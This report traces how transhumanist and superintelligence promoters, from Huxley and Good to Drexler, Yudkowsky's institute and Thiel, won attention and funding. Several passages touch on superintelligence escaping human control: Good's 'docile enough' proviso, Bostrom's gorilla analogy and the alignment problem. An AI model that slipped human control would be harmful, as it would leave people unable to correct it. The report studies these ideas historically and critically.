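# How commercial and scientific promoters shape ideas of human enhancement and superintelligence

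## What are transhumanism and superintelligence, and who promotes them?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system or other mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The two ideas have separate origins, but since the 1990s many of the same people have argued for both. This report uses "promoter" neutrally to mean a person or organisation that publicly advocates a technological future of this kind and seeks money, talent or political support for it.

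### The terms

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise someone's abilities above the normal or healthy level. Giving a memory drug to a patient with dementia is treatment, but a healthy student who takes the same drug before an exam is enhancing herself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known transhumanists, listed such technologies in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), including genetic tests on embryos, drugs for concentration and mood, prosthetics and cosmetic surgery. A good deal of enhancement is therefore fairly mundane, but transhumanists want to go much further. Many of them think, for instance, that medicine should aim to abolish ageing itself and not only treat the diseases of old age.

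Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though companies define it differently. The word "general" means that the system can handle many kinds of task. Computers have beaten human world champions at chess since 1997, as the ecologist Salvador Pueyo notes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), but a chess program cannot draft a contract or diagnose a rash. A single system that could do all three, and learn an unfamiliar office job as a trainee does, would be a candidate for AGI.

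In *FAQ*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that proved theorems better than every living mathematician would qualify only if it also outdid the best people in practically every other field, such as diplomacy, fiction writing and surgery. The definition does not require a computer, so a human brain with extra circuitry could also qualify.

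The singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee later events. People use the word loosely, so the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated a loose sense, in which technology changes ever faster with unpredictable results, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopted a sense between the two, a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

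Chalmers illustrated the strict sense with an example from a 1996 article by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose AI researchers as capable as humans need two years of work, as they experience time, to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, by the end of which speed has doubled infinitely often. Chalmers noted that physics rules this out, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument. Chalmers still thought that speed and intelligence might climb far beyond the human level in a short time before they reached a physical limit.

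### From Huxley to Bostrom

Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, gave transhumanism its name. Many histories, Bostrom's among them, date the word to 1927. The historian Ingrid Dunér went through Huxley's papers and found a later date. According to Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, he hit on the term in a private note of February 1951, used it in a lecture in Washington that April, and reached a wide audience only with an essay of 1957. (The French engineer Jean Coutrot had written of *transhumanisme* in 1937, but he meant a union of different humanisms and had no interest in evolving a new kind of human.)

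In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which a journal reprinted in 2015, Huxley compared humanity to someone who finds himself managing director of evolution without having applied for the job. Huxley, who also supported eugenics, wanted better education, less ugly towns, a policy on population growth and techniques of spiritual development. He wrote little about machines and did not mention computers, which may surprise readers familiar with today's debates.

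The machines came from elsewhere. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and might take control, and the British statistician I. J. Good described a runaway growth of machine intelligence in 1959; Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists both in a timeline of early arguments. But the version that everybody quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

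1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
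5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Bostrom, in his history, and Chalmers both stop quoting just before the proviso that the machine be docile. The omission is unfortunate because much of the later debate about AI risk is over whether anyone can meet that condition.

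Chalmers restated the argument for superintelligence as a series of premises: there will be AI at the human level, then AI beyond any human, then AI far beyond. Each premise holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a deliberate ban or lack of interest. He also conceded that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between quite different systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a commentary carried by IEET, a transhumanist-leaning think tank, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define the levels. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison ("more intelligent than the most intelligent human"), so the definitions depend on the same measure that a critic would question.

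The argument has a further gap between steps 3 and 4. Good showed why each machine might improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, with the gains continuing to halve. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion needs gains that hold steady or grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion, later treated the rate of return on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

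Good's paper also openly discusses money. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, a thousandth of that estimate, and thought even this would be hard to raise before the machine was built. He predicted that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He expected that people and computers working closely together would achieve feats, perhaps by 1980, that would bring in large grants.

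Transhumanism gained an organised following in California in the late 1980s. In 1988 Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine named after an invented opposite of entropy. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom thought the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list. The anthropologist Abou Farman writes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that many Extropians had come from a space-exploration group called L-5. The Extropians' early principles leaned libertarian, though More later toned this down.

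Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked superintelligent machines to human enhancement at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

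In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. They wanted it to welcome transhumanists of all political views, gain academic respectability and shed the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its founding FAQ. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which treated Good's intelligence explosion as something humanity would have to survive. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humans could end up in the same position. Their one advantage, in his view, is that they move first and can choose the starting conditions. Chalmers remarked in 2010 that academics had mostly ignored the subject, but by 2018 Pueyo could point to research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and to leading figures in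 the AI industry who took superintelligence seriously.

### Why the two programmes joined

Huxley's idea of enhanced humans and Good's idea of a thinking machine did not depend on each other. Vinge connected them in one way by treating enhancement as a route to superintelligence. He called this route "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably easier than building an intelligent machine, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

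Promoters also expect superintelligence to deliver enhancement. If a machine can do science far better than people, it can presumably work out how to stop ageing. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion. He also devoted much of his paper to uploading, the proposal to scan a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer.

Some transhumanists fear an intelligence explosion and regard fusing the human mind with computers as humanity's only hope of surviving it, according to Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*. On this view, people need enhancement to keep up with machines. But enhancement might not be enough, since Vinge imagined machines that think a million times faster than people, and an enhanced mind would still rely partly on a biological brain. He also worried that enhanced people would form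 "a rather sinister elite" with all the aggression that evolution bred into humans.

Not every transhumanist links the movement to superintelligence. Thomas describes some who see AI as a useful tool but put their hopes in genetic engineering and drugs, and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence or mind uploading being feasible. The link is strong mainly among people who expect an intelligence explosion soon.

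### What promoters can gain

Promoters stand to gain different things if people believe them. A scientist can gain grants, students, a reputation and perhaps credit for founding a new field. An investor owns part of a company and profits when other buyers come to expect great success from it, which can happen long before the technology exists. A donor gets no financial return but gains some influence over which problems other people spend their careers on. A company can gain customers, capital, recruits and favorable regulation.

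One person or firm can fill several of these roles. Max More wrote much of the philosophy of transhumanism and has also run Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Google, a company, acted as a donor when it funded Singularity University, which Dunér traces to transhumanist ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts made the singularity famous, rejects the name "transhumanist", as Thomas points out. What people advocate and what they would gain by it are therefore a better guide than labels, though someone who profits from a claim may still be right about it.

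Many of the donors and much of the theory come from overlapping groups. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. A follower might compare buying malaria nets with paying for research on AI risk, and some of the movement's donors chose the research. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists give great weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, where people try to reason more accurately and have discussed superintelligence for years.

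### The case that promoters make

More, in *H+: True Transhumanism* (Metanexus), defined transhumanism as a philosophy and a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition" through science and technology. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, rejected the assumption, which he found in practically all political thinking, that the human condition is "at root a constant". His reason, given in *Transhumanist Values*, was that the thoughts and experiences open to human beings are presumably "only a tiny part of what is possible". People may be unable to grasp what a radically enhanced life would be like, just as a chimpanzee cannot grasp what it is like to be human. Bostrom wanted enhancements to be safe and available to all, and transhumanists defend a right to refuse them as well as a right to use them.

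The chimpanzee comparison is a good reason to think that better lives than ours are possible, but a weaker reason to think that any particular change would lead to one, because people cannot easily judge in advance an enhanced life they are unable to imagine.

Thomas is harsher, doubting that a transhumanist could ever conclude that the dangers of these technologies outweigh the benefits, even though More describes transhumanism as including the study of those dangers. This objection is too strong if it means that transhumanists ignore danger, since Vinge named human extinction as a possible outcome and Bostrom wrote a whole book about the dangers of superintelligence. Yet Vinge also insisted that if the singularity can happen, it will, whatever governments do. A promoter can therefore be frank about the risks without treating a decision not to build the technology as an option.

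### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions and goals people treat as important, as distinct from influence over what they conclude. Promoters can try to set the agenda in research, law or public discussion, and may succeed in one without succeeding in the others.

Chalmers is an example of how promoters can influence research. He had been interested in these ideas since his student days, but he credits an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference for enthusiasts, with spurring him to think further. He then wrote a long paper, which was followed by a symposium of 26 contributions, and he responded to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The organisers got a prominent philosopher to work on their question, but they did not dictate his views. He thought the enthusiasts relied too much on hardware trends, and he expected human-level AI later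 than many of them did.

Pueyo objected that researchers had framed superintelligence as a technical problem of matching a machine's goals to its programmer's, and had seldom questioned the economic system in which companies would build it.

Advocates may help to raise a subject, but their opponents may then draft the legislation on it. Bostrom's history describes how the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed making inheritable genetic modification of humans a "crime against humanity", alongside torture and genocide.

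An idea can attract wide public attention without many people acting on it. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who launched cryonics in the 1960s, got a book deal with Doubleday, translations into 11 languages and an appearance on Johnny Carson's television show, but Farman reports that hardly anyone volunteered to be frozen.

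## How can a promise about the future change what gets funded?

Ettinger's campaign for cryonics won plenty of attention but hardly any volunteers. Other promises about the future have brought in billions of dollars. Since the 1990s, the sociology of expectations has tried to explain how, by studying how claims about future technology affect funding, careers and policy in the present. Researchers in this field mostly study what people do after hearing a forecast, not whether the forecast is true.

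### From a promise to an obligation

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defined expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". An expectation in this sense describes what a technology will be able to do, and it circulates before the technology exists. Van Lente (1993) made the central argument about expectations in *Promising technology*, which is that promises turn into requirements.

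Suppose a chemist tells a ministry that a new kind of membrane could halve the energy it takes to desalinate seawater. Officials who find the claim credible may put membranes on a list of promising fields, which she can then cite when she applies for a grant. To get the grant she has to write down targets and dates, so a possibility becomes something her laboratory has committed to doing. The officials would look foolish if they dropped the field after a year, so they also have a reason to protect it while it still has nothing to sell. Then a laboratory abroad hears about the grant and asks its own ministry for money, arguing that the country is falling behind.

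Van Lente studied the effects of expectations at several scales. At the chemical company AKZO, they shaped the agenda of a single research project and protected it. On a larger scale, a community formed around the promise of membrane technology. The largest case he studied was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

Companies and governments can join such a race without believing the promise. Suppose entering a field costs a company $10 million, and staying out will cost it $200 million if the technology works and competitors have it. If entering would avert the whole loss, it is worth entering whenever the technology has more than a 5 per cent chance of working (10/200). A company that thinks the technology 90 per cent likely to fail will therefore still join, so heavy spending on a technology is weak evidence that the spenders expect it to work. Each company that joins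 also makes the field look more serious to the next one.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, thought promises were especially important before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can demonstrate its value and somebody has to keep funding it. This is also when failure is easiest to explain away. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observed that when a technology disappoints, people blame a shortage of resources: "too little money, too much legislation, society was not ready". By that reasoning, a poor result is an argument for a bigger grant. That argument is sometimes correct, which makes the excuse hard to dismiss. Promoters don't need the excuse when their promises are set too far ahead for anyone to check, which Andreu Belsunces calls deep hype.

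A bigger promise does not always bring more investment. According to *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, open-ended promises about nanotechnology influenced policy debates but made innovators reluctant to invest in particular products, because nobody had specified the eventual demand. This led to a "waiting game" in fields such as nano-enabled drug delivery.

The mechanism also describes how a successful promise works, but it doesn't predict which promises will succeed. Many chemists have asked ministries for funding and received none. *The business of expectations* examines why some promises are more influential than others, and treats the sociology of expectations as a useful but partial guide.

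### What a country is ready to hear

Whether a promise changes what gets funded may depend partly on what its audience already wants. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. People in both countries had long connected it with nationhood, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as a responsible regulator that had to contain a potentially runaway technology, while the South Korean state pursued "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

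Jasanoff and Kim called a shared picture of this kind a sociotechnical imaginary. Jasanoff later extended the idea from nations to companies, professions and social movements. *Shaping the future*, by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, quotes her revised definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. An expectation about membranes can help a laboratory get a grant this year. An imaginary is broader and less tied to anyone's immediate goals, and it may explain why ministers were willing to listen to that sort of promise. Imagined futures help to justify spending on science, and, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, scientific advances then reaffirm the state's standing as a steward of the public good.

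Most futures that promoters describe never gain wide acceptance. In 2015, Stephen Hilgartner used the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small elite holds and promotes but that the wider society has not taken up. The term is useful because it distinguishes elite support from wide acceptance. Hendriks and colleagues give the example of Sweden, where plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air won support from technical experts and some policymakers but not from the wider society.

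Using an imaginary to explain a country's funding of a technology is circular if the funding is the only evidence that the country holds the imaginary. Evidence from before the funding decision would help, but Hendriks and colleagues found fewer than ten historical studies among the 306 articles they reviewed. Most of the articles looked at recent cases, in which it is hard to tell whether a vision lasts.

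### Space colonies: attention without the $30 billion

The historian Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneer" for a technically trained person who designs a radical future technology in detail and campaigns for it. In *California Dreamin'*, McCray treats the engineering as at least as important as the vision. Visioneers do calculations, publish designs and look for money, often outside the usual system of grants and peer review.

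His model is Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton particle physicist who had tried and failed to become an astronaut. In the autumn of 1969, O'Neill ran a weekly seminar for his best students and asked them whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilisation. He came to think it was not, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes a lot of energy. He proposed closed habitats in open space instead. Workers would mine the Moon for building material and launch it with electromagnetic catapults called mass drivers, as Distillations' *A Future without Limits* explains.

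Using several optimistic assumptions, O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion. The Apollo programme had cost about $25 billion, so the figure was enormous but not absurd, and he told people it was time "to cash in on Apollo".

In May 1974 he held a small meeting at Princeton, with seed money from a foundation started by Stewart Brand, a leading figure in the American counterculture. *The New York Times* reported it on the front page. In the summer of 1975 he worked with about thirty scientists, engineers and students on a longer study, hosted by Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center. He testified before Congress and, like Ettinger, appeared on Carson's programme. By 1980 dozens of pro-space groups claimed a total of about 40,000 members, and two years later the number had tripled. Jerry Brown, the governor of California, had made his name by talking about an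 era of limits, but in 1977 he told a crowd that space colonies were only a question of "when and how".

O'Neill never got the $30 billion. He won attention and enough resources for studies, but no agency committed to building anything. One reason may be that a colony is hard to start small. A government can give a chemist $100,000 and judge the results, but a tenth of a space colony can't house anyone. The movement split in the early 1980s over the commercial and military use of space. It did have results on a smaller scale. One of O'Neill's admirers helped start a company whose rocket motor was eventually used in SpaceShipOne, which in 2004 made the first privately funded human spaceflight.

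Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, doubted that visioneers are a distinct kind of person. The category is fuzzy, since many engineers have visionary moments, but this may not matter much for the study of funding. The word is still useful for describing people who back a promise with calculations, which officials find harder to dismiss than novels.

### Drexler and the machines that build

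Eric Drexler, an MIT student, was one of O'Neill's research assistants and helped him build a prototype mass driver. He later joined the board of the L5 Society, the space group from which many Extropians came. By the late 1970s Drexler had turned from very large structures to very small ones. In a 1981 paper he argued that engineers who could design protein molecules could make molecular machines, that these could make better machines, and that the process would eventually produce devices built to "complex atomic specifications".

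Drexler took the idea to the public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. The book centred on "assemblers", hypothetical machines no bigger than a protein that could put atoms together into almost any object. Drexler argued that such machines were possible because living cells already contain molecular machines. Besides cheap manufacturing, the book promised artificial intelligence that would do the engineering and cell-repair machines that would cure nearly every disease and make ageing optional, according to the Foresight Institute, and it made a case for freezing the dying until those machines arrived. It also warned that self-copying assemblers might spread out of control and destroy everything, a danger that became known as "gray goo".

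Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto the same year to promote the idea. They recruited first from the space movement and then from Silicon Valley. Apple and Sun Microsystems sponsored conferences. John Walker of Autodesk, which sold design software, gave support "to position ourselves to benefit from the advent of nanotechnology". He reasoned that nobody could design molecular structures without molecular design software, so Autodesk might profit no matter who built the machines. Jim Bennett, who helped launch the institute, recalled that a typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and gave a few thousand.

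This is how a promise about the future can affect private funding. The institute used some of its private money to offer prizes for progress towards atomically precise products. One offers $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. The institute set that target in 1996, and nobody had claimed the prize twenty years later.

### The government buys a different nanotechnology

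In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, describes Drexler's testimony as well judged. He told the senators that control over individual molecules could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient than anything then known, which suited politicians worried about both the environment and American competitiveness. Gore was enthusiastic and brought up a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman had speculated about arranging atoms one by one.

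Many laboratory scientists were much less pleased, and complained that Drexler's admirers were using up credibility that others had earned through experiments. In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, set out to rid nanotechnology of exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. He and his allies succeeded. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech in January 2000, and by 2004 federal agencies were handing out almost a billion dollars a year. California added a $100 million programme, hoping to rival Silicon Valley's success with microchips. Other governments followed, as we would expect if rivals fear missing out.

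The sober version of nanotechnology also came with large promises. Science managers forecast a world market of $1 trillion by 2015 and two million new jobs. McCray noted in 2005 that the main products so far were stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics.

McCray calls Drexler and his colleagues the vanguard of a wave that ended in support for "more conventional and staid research programs". But McCray also lists motives for that support that had nothing to do with Drexler, including foreign competition, the growing commercialisation of university science and some arguments left over from the Cold War. New instruments mattered too. Two IBM researchers in Zurich had built the scanning tunnelling microscope, which makes images of individual atoms, and in 1990 two others reported that they had used one to spell out "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. A member of Congress who wanted to fund nanoscale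 research could cite that result without relying on Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

Drexler thought that other people had taken over his word. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) argued that the vision of machines building with atomic control had made "nanotechnology" a buzzword and started the global race. In his view, officials then defined the word so broadly that specialists in unrelated fields could attach it to their existing work. Some evidence supports this. The government's definition covered research at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres on structures with novel properties, which includes a good deal of ordinary chemistry and materials science. The number of National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from the low tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003. Some of that growth must have been new research and some relabelling, but a count of titles doesn't show how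 much of each.

Drexler's own kind of nanotechnology got no money. Turney describes him as "gradually frozen out" of the well-funded programmes. Some years into the initiative, The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to at least testing Drexler's ideas, reported that no federal research money had gone to his proposals, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. An earlier article in the journal had maintained that lawmakers believed they were investing in molecular manufacturing. If so, Drexler's promise raised money that his critics then spent, but this account rests on a guess about what the lawmakers believed.

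### The exchange of 2003

The best-known of those critics was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University. He had once called himself a fan of Drexler's. By 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible, for two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to steer many atoms at once. Its manipulators would themselves consist of atoms, so they could not all fit into so small a space.
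- **Sticky fingers.** An atom would bond to the manipulator that carried it and would not come off in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed fingers of any sort. The cell's own machinery builds proteins without them, he wrote, and an assembler could likewise bring reactive molecules together in a chosen position and let them bond. The magazine C&EN published an exchange between them that December. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. His new objection was that enzymes work in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler replied the following June, in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled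 synthesis needs water.

The published letters from readers leaned towards Drexler. Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate* includes a count by Ralph Merkle, a long-standing advocate of molecular manufacturing. Of eight published letters, five supported molecular manufacturing, one opposed it and two seemed sceptical. Eight letters chosen by an editor do not settle a question in chemistry, and arguing that no stated law of physics forbids a machine falls well short of showing how to build it.

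Both sides of the dispute over the chemistry agreed that public support was at stake. C&EN's editors reported that Smalley thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened that support. Such talk had become hard to ignore after the computer scientist Bill Joy's gloomy essay in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* in 2002. Drexler accused the leaders of the funding coalition of narrowing the field because they feared public alarm would interfere with their money. The Foresight Institute concedes that gray goo put scientists off, because they did not want people to blame them for dangers they considered impossible or to expect medical miracles they could not yet see how to perform.

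A promise of unlimited power is also a threat, and a funding coalition may want the promise without the threat. Drexler had offered both. Smalley's motive does not make his chemistry wrong, and he may well have rejected assemblers on scientific grounds alone. But a purely scientific disagreement would not explain why agencies did not fund even the cheap experiments that might have settled it.

### Human enhancement becomes an official goal

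Roco had worked to free nanotechnology of wild claims, but in 2002 he co-edited a government report that made very bold ones. He and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation, produced *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* from a workshop that the foundation and the Department of Commerce had sponsored in December 2001. They argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging and together could make people healthier, stronger and cleverer. The contributors anticipated direct links between brains and machines. The editors suggested that the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity, and they recommended making the enhancement of human performance a national research priority.

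Transhumanists had been saying much of this for more than a decade, but on mailing lists and at their own conferences. Here it came from officials of a government agency that awards grants, though it was still what Hilgartner calls a vanguard vision.

Enhancement did not attract money on anything like the same scale as nanotechnology. Many federal agencies had joined a formal nanotechnology initiative and paid for the research out of their own budgets, but they set up no such programme for enhancement. Roco and Bainbridge organised more conferences and edited more volumes. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did pay for work on brain–machine interfaces and soldiers' performance. But a DARPA official had already described such programmes at the 2001 workshop, so the agency can hardly have got the idea from the report.

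The report had a clearer effect in Europe. The European Commission convened an expert group on converging technologies, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur, which published an alternative in 2004. The group accepted that the technologies were converging but rejected individual enhancement as the purpose. It wanted governments to start with public goals, such as better health care or cleaner energy, and then ask which technologies would help. It preferred engineering *for* the mind to engineering *of* the mind. The Commission later funded several studies of convergence, many of them about its social and ethical aspects.

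Europe's response shows that promoters can set an agenda without persuading people of their views. Roco and Bainbridge got European officials to spend two years on a question that few of them would otherwise have asked, but the officials' advisers reached a different answer from Roco and Bainbridge.

### Did promises of transcendence pay for robots?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that authors in robotics and AI raised their field's prestige and improved its chances of funding by offering salvation as well as new technology. He studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, by Ray Kurzweil and by others who predicted that people would move their minds into machines and live on in a virtual world. Geraci found in these books the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which believers feel alienated from a corrupt world,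 expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to new bodies fit to live in it.

Geraci is persuasive about the resemblance and fairly persuasive about prestige. Moravec and Kurzweil reached many more readers with their books than a paper on robot navigation could, and journalists treated them as guides to the future. Geraci drew on fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked, as well as on the books.

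The argument that prestige led to funding is weaker. The American military had been paying for mobile robots since the 1960s, two decades before Moravec's *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, and it had an obvious use for vehicles that could drive themselves. Moravec's own laboratory worked on robot navigation, which the military could want for reasons unrelated to immortality. To show that the promises brought in funds, Geraci would need evidence such as a programme officer who approved a project because of them, or laboratories that promised transcendence and received more funding than similar laboratories that did not. Popular books may have helped less directly, by making robotics seem important to voters and students, but such an effect would be hard to detect.

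### How to tell whether promotion made a difference

Promotion affected funding if, without it, there would have been less money, or the money would have come later or gone to other work or other people. A campaign that comes before a grant does not show this, since something else, such as a new microscope, may have led to both.

Enthusiasts often say that Feynman's 1959 talk started nanotechnology. In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, Toumey (2008) asked whether the talk had led important scientists to do things they would not have done otherwise. He considered three possibilities. Feynman might have been an apostle, whose followers deliberately carried out his plan. He might have been like Gregor Mendel, who discovered the principles of genetics first but whose successors rediscovered them independently. Or he might have been like Nostradamus, whose readers match his prophecies to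 events afterwards. Toumey traced how often scientists had cited the talk and asked some of the scientists behind three breakthroughs, including the tunnelling microscope, what had influenced them. He investigated the influence of Drexler's 1981 paper as well.

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, and they can rule out a claim that a promise inspired later work. Drexler cannot have inspired the tunnelling microscope, because its inventors had it working before his paper appeared. Feynman's talk came early enough, but The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) records that it attracted little attention at the time and that the research he suggested did not begin immediately. A long gap between a promise and the work it supposedly inspired is some evidence that the promise was overlooked, as Mendel's work was, or matched to later events in hindsight, as Nostradamus's prophecies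 were.

A record of influence is stronger evidence, particularly when the person reporting it has nothing to gain. Toumey points to a very strong example, in which Smalley, while scorning Drexler in 2003, acknowledged that *Engines of Creation* had led him to take an active interest in nanotechnology. Promoters' own recollections are weaker evidence. Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, sensibly interviewed engineers and scientists as well as transhumanists to learn whether transhumanist visions affect technological development. Such interviews can show that people felt an influence, but they seldom show what those people would have done without it.

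The law that put the nanotechnology initiative on a permanent footing in December 2003 requires officials to consider its possible use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Two promoters, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, had testified to the House Science Committee that April, so the hearing could have led to the clause. The case for this would be much stronger if a draft of the bill from before the hearing lacked the clause, but a draft that already contained it would rule out the hearing as the source.

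Promoters' influence also depends on what the money bought. If they ask for molecular assemblers and the government funds coatings and cosmetics, they may have affected the budget's size or name, but they did not choose the research. By this measure Drexler had little success, even if he helped popularize the word "nanotechnology".

O'Neill and Drexler campaigned in similar ways, with designs, a popular book, a non-profit institute and testimony to Congress, but only Drexler's subject, nanotechnology, went on to receive billions. This suggests that such a campaign is not enough by itself. Drexler's campaign may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from nanotechnology's other advantages, which included microscopes, industrial interest and laboratories that could absorb grants of any size. A fair test would compare two fields with equally good instruments and commercial prospects,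 only one of which had a promoter like Drexler.

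## How did donors and investors bring superintelligence into AI companies?

While O'Neill and Drexler took their plans to Congress, promoters of superintelligence in the 2000s mostly sought money from rich individuals, who could decide without a committee and sometimes already shared the vision. The sums were small at first, but many of the same people took part in later, much larger deals.

### From a mailing list to an institute

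On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged twenty, posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list and two similar lists. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky calls an AI "Friendly" if its goals stay good for people even after it has redesigned itself.

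The founders meant to build superintelligence themselves. In 2001 they started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, and cancelled it two years later.

Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building one as soon as possible makes sense if great intelligence brings good values with it, but otherwise it is dangerous to hurry until someone works out how to give a machine the right goals. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

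The institute's official purpose changed slowly. In 2007 it was still "developing" an AGI, though a "safe, stable" one. By 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to raise humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The 2013 version mentioned building a superintelligence only as something to do "as necessary". By 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development.

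### Thiel's bet

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, became the institute's best-known early donor. He led a drive from December 2005 to February 2006 that matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and he joined the board of advisers before the drive ended. In May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund, according to *Thiel Foundation*, an entry in Live Forever Club's directory of longevity organisations. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists his foundation's total donations as $1,627,000.

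Thiel explained how an investor should think about all this in a talk at the institute's 2007 conference, which Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* summarises. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The singularity could go very well or very badly for humanity.
2. If it goes badly, nobody will be around to collect. Someone who correctly predicts the end of the world "will still not make a lot of money".
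3. If it goes well, a single company or team will probably "be worth more than everything else put together".
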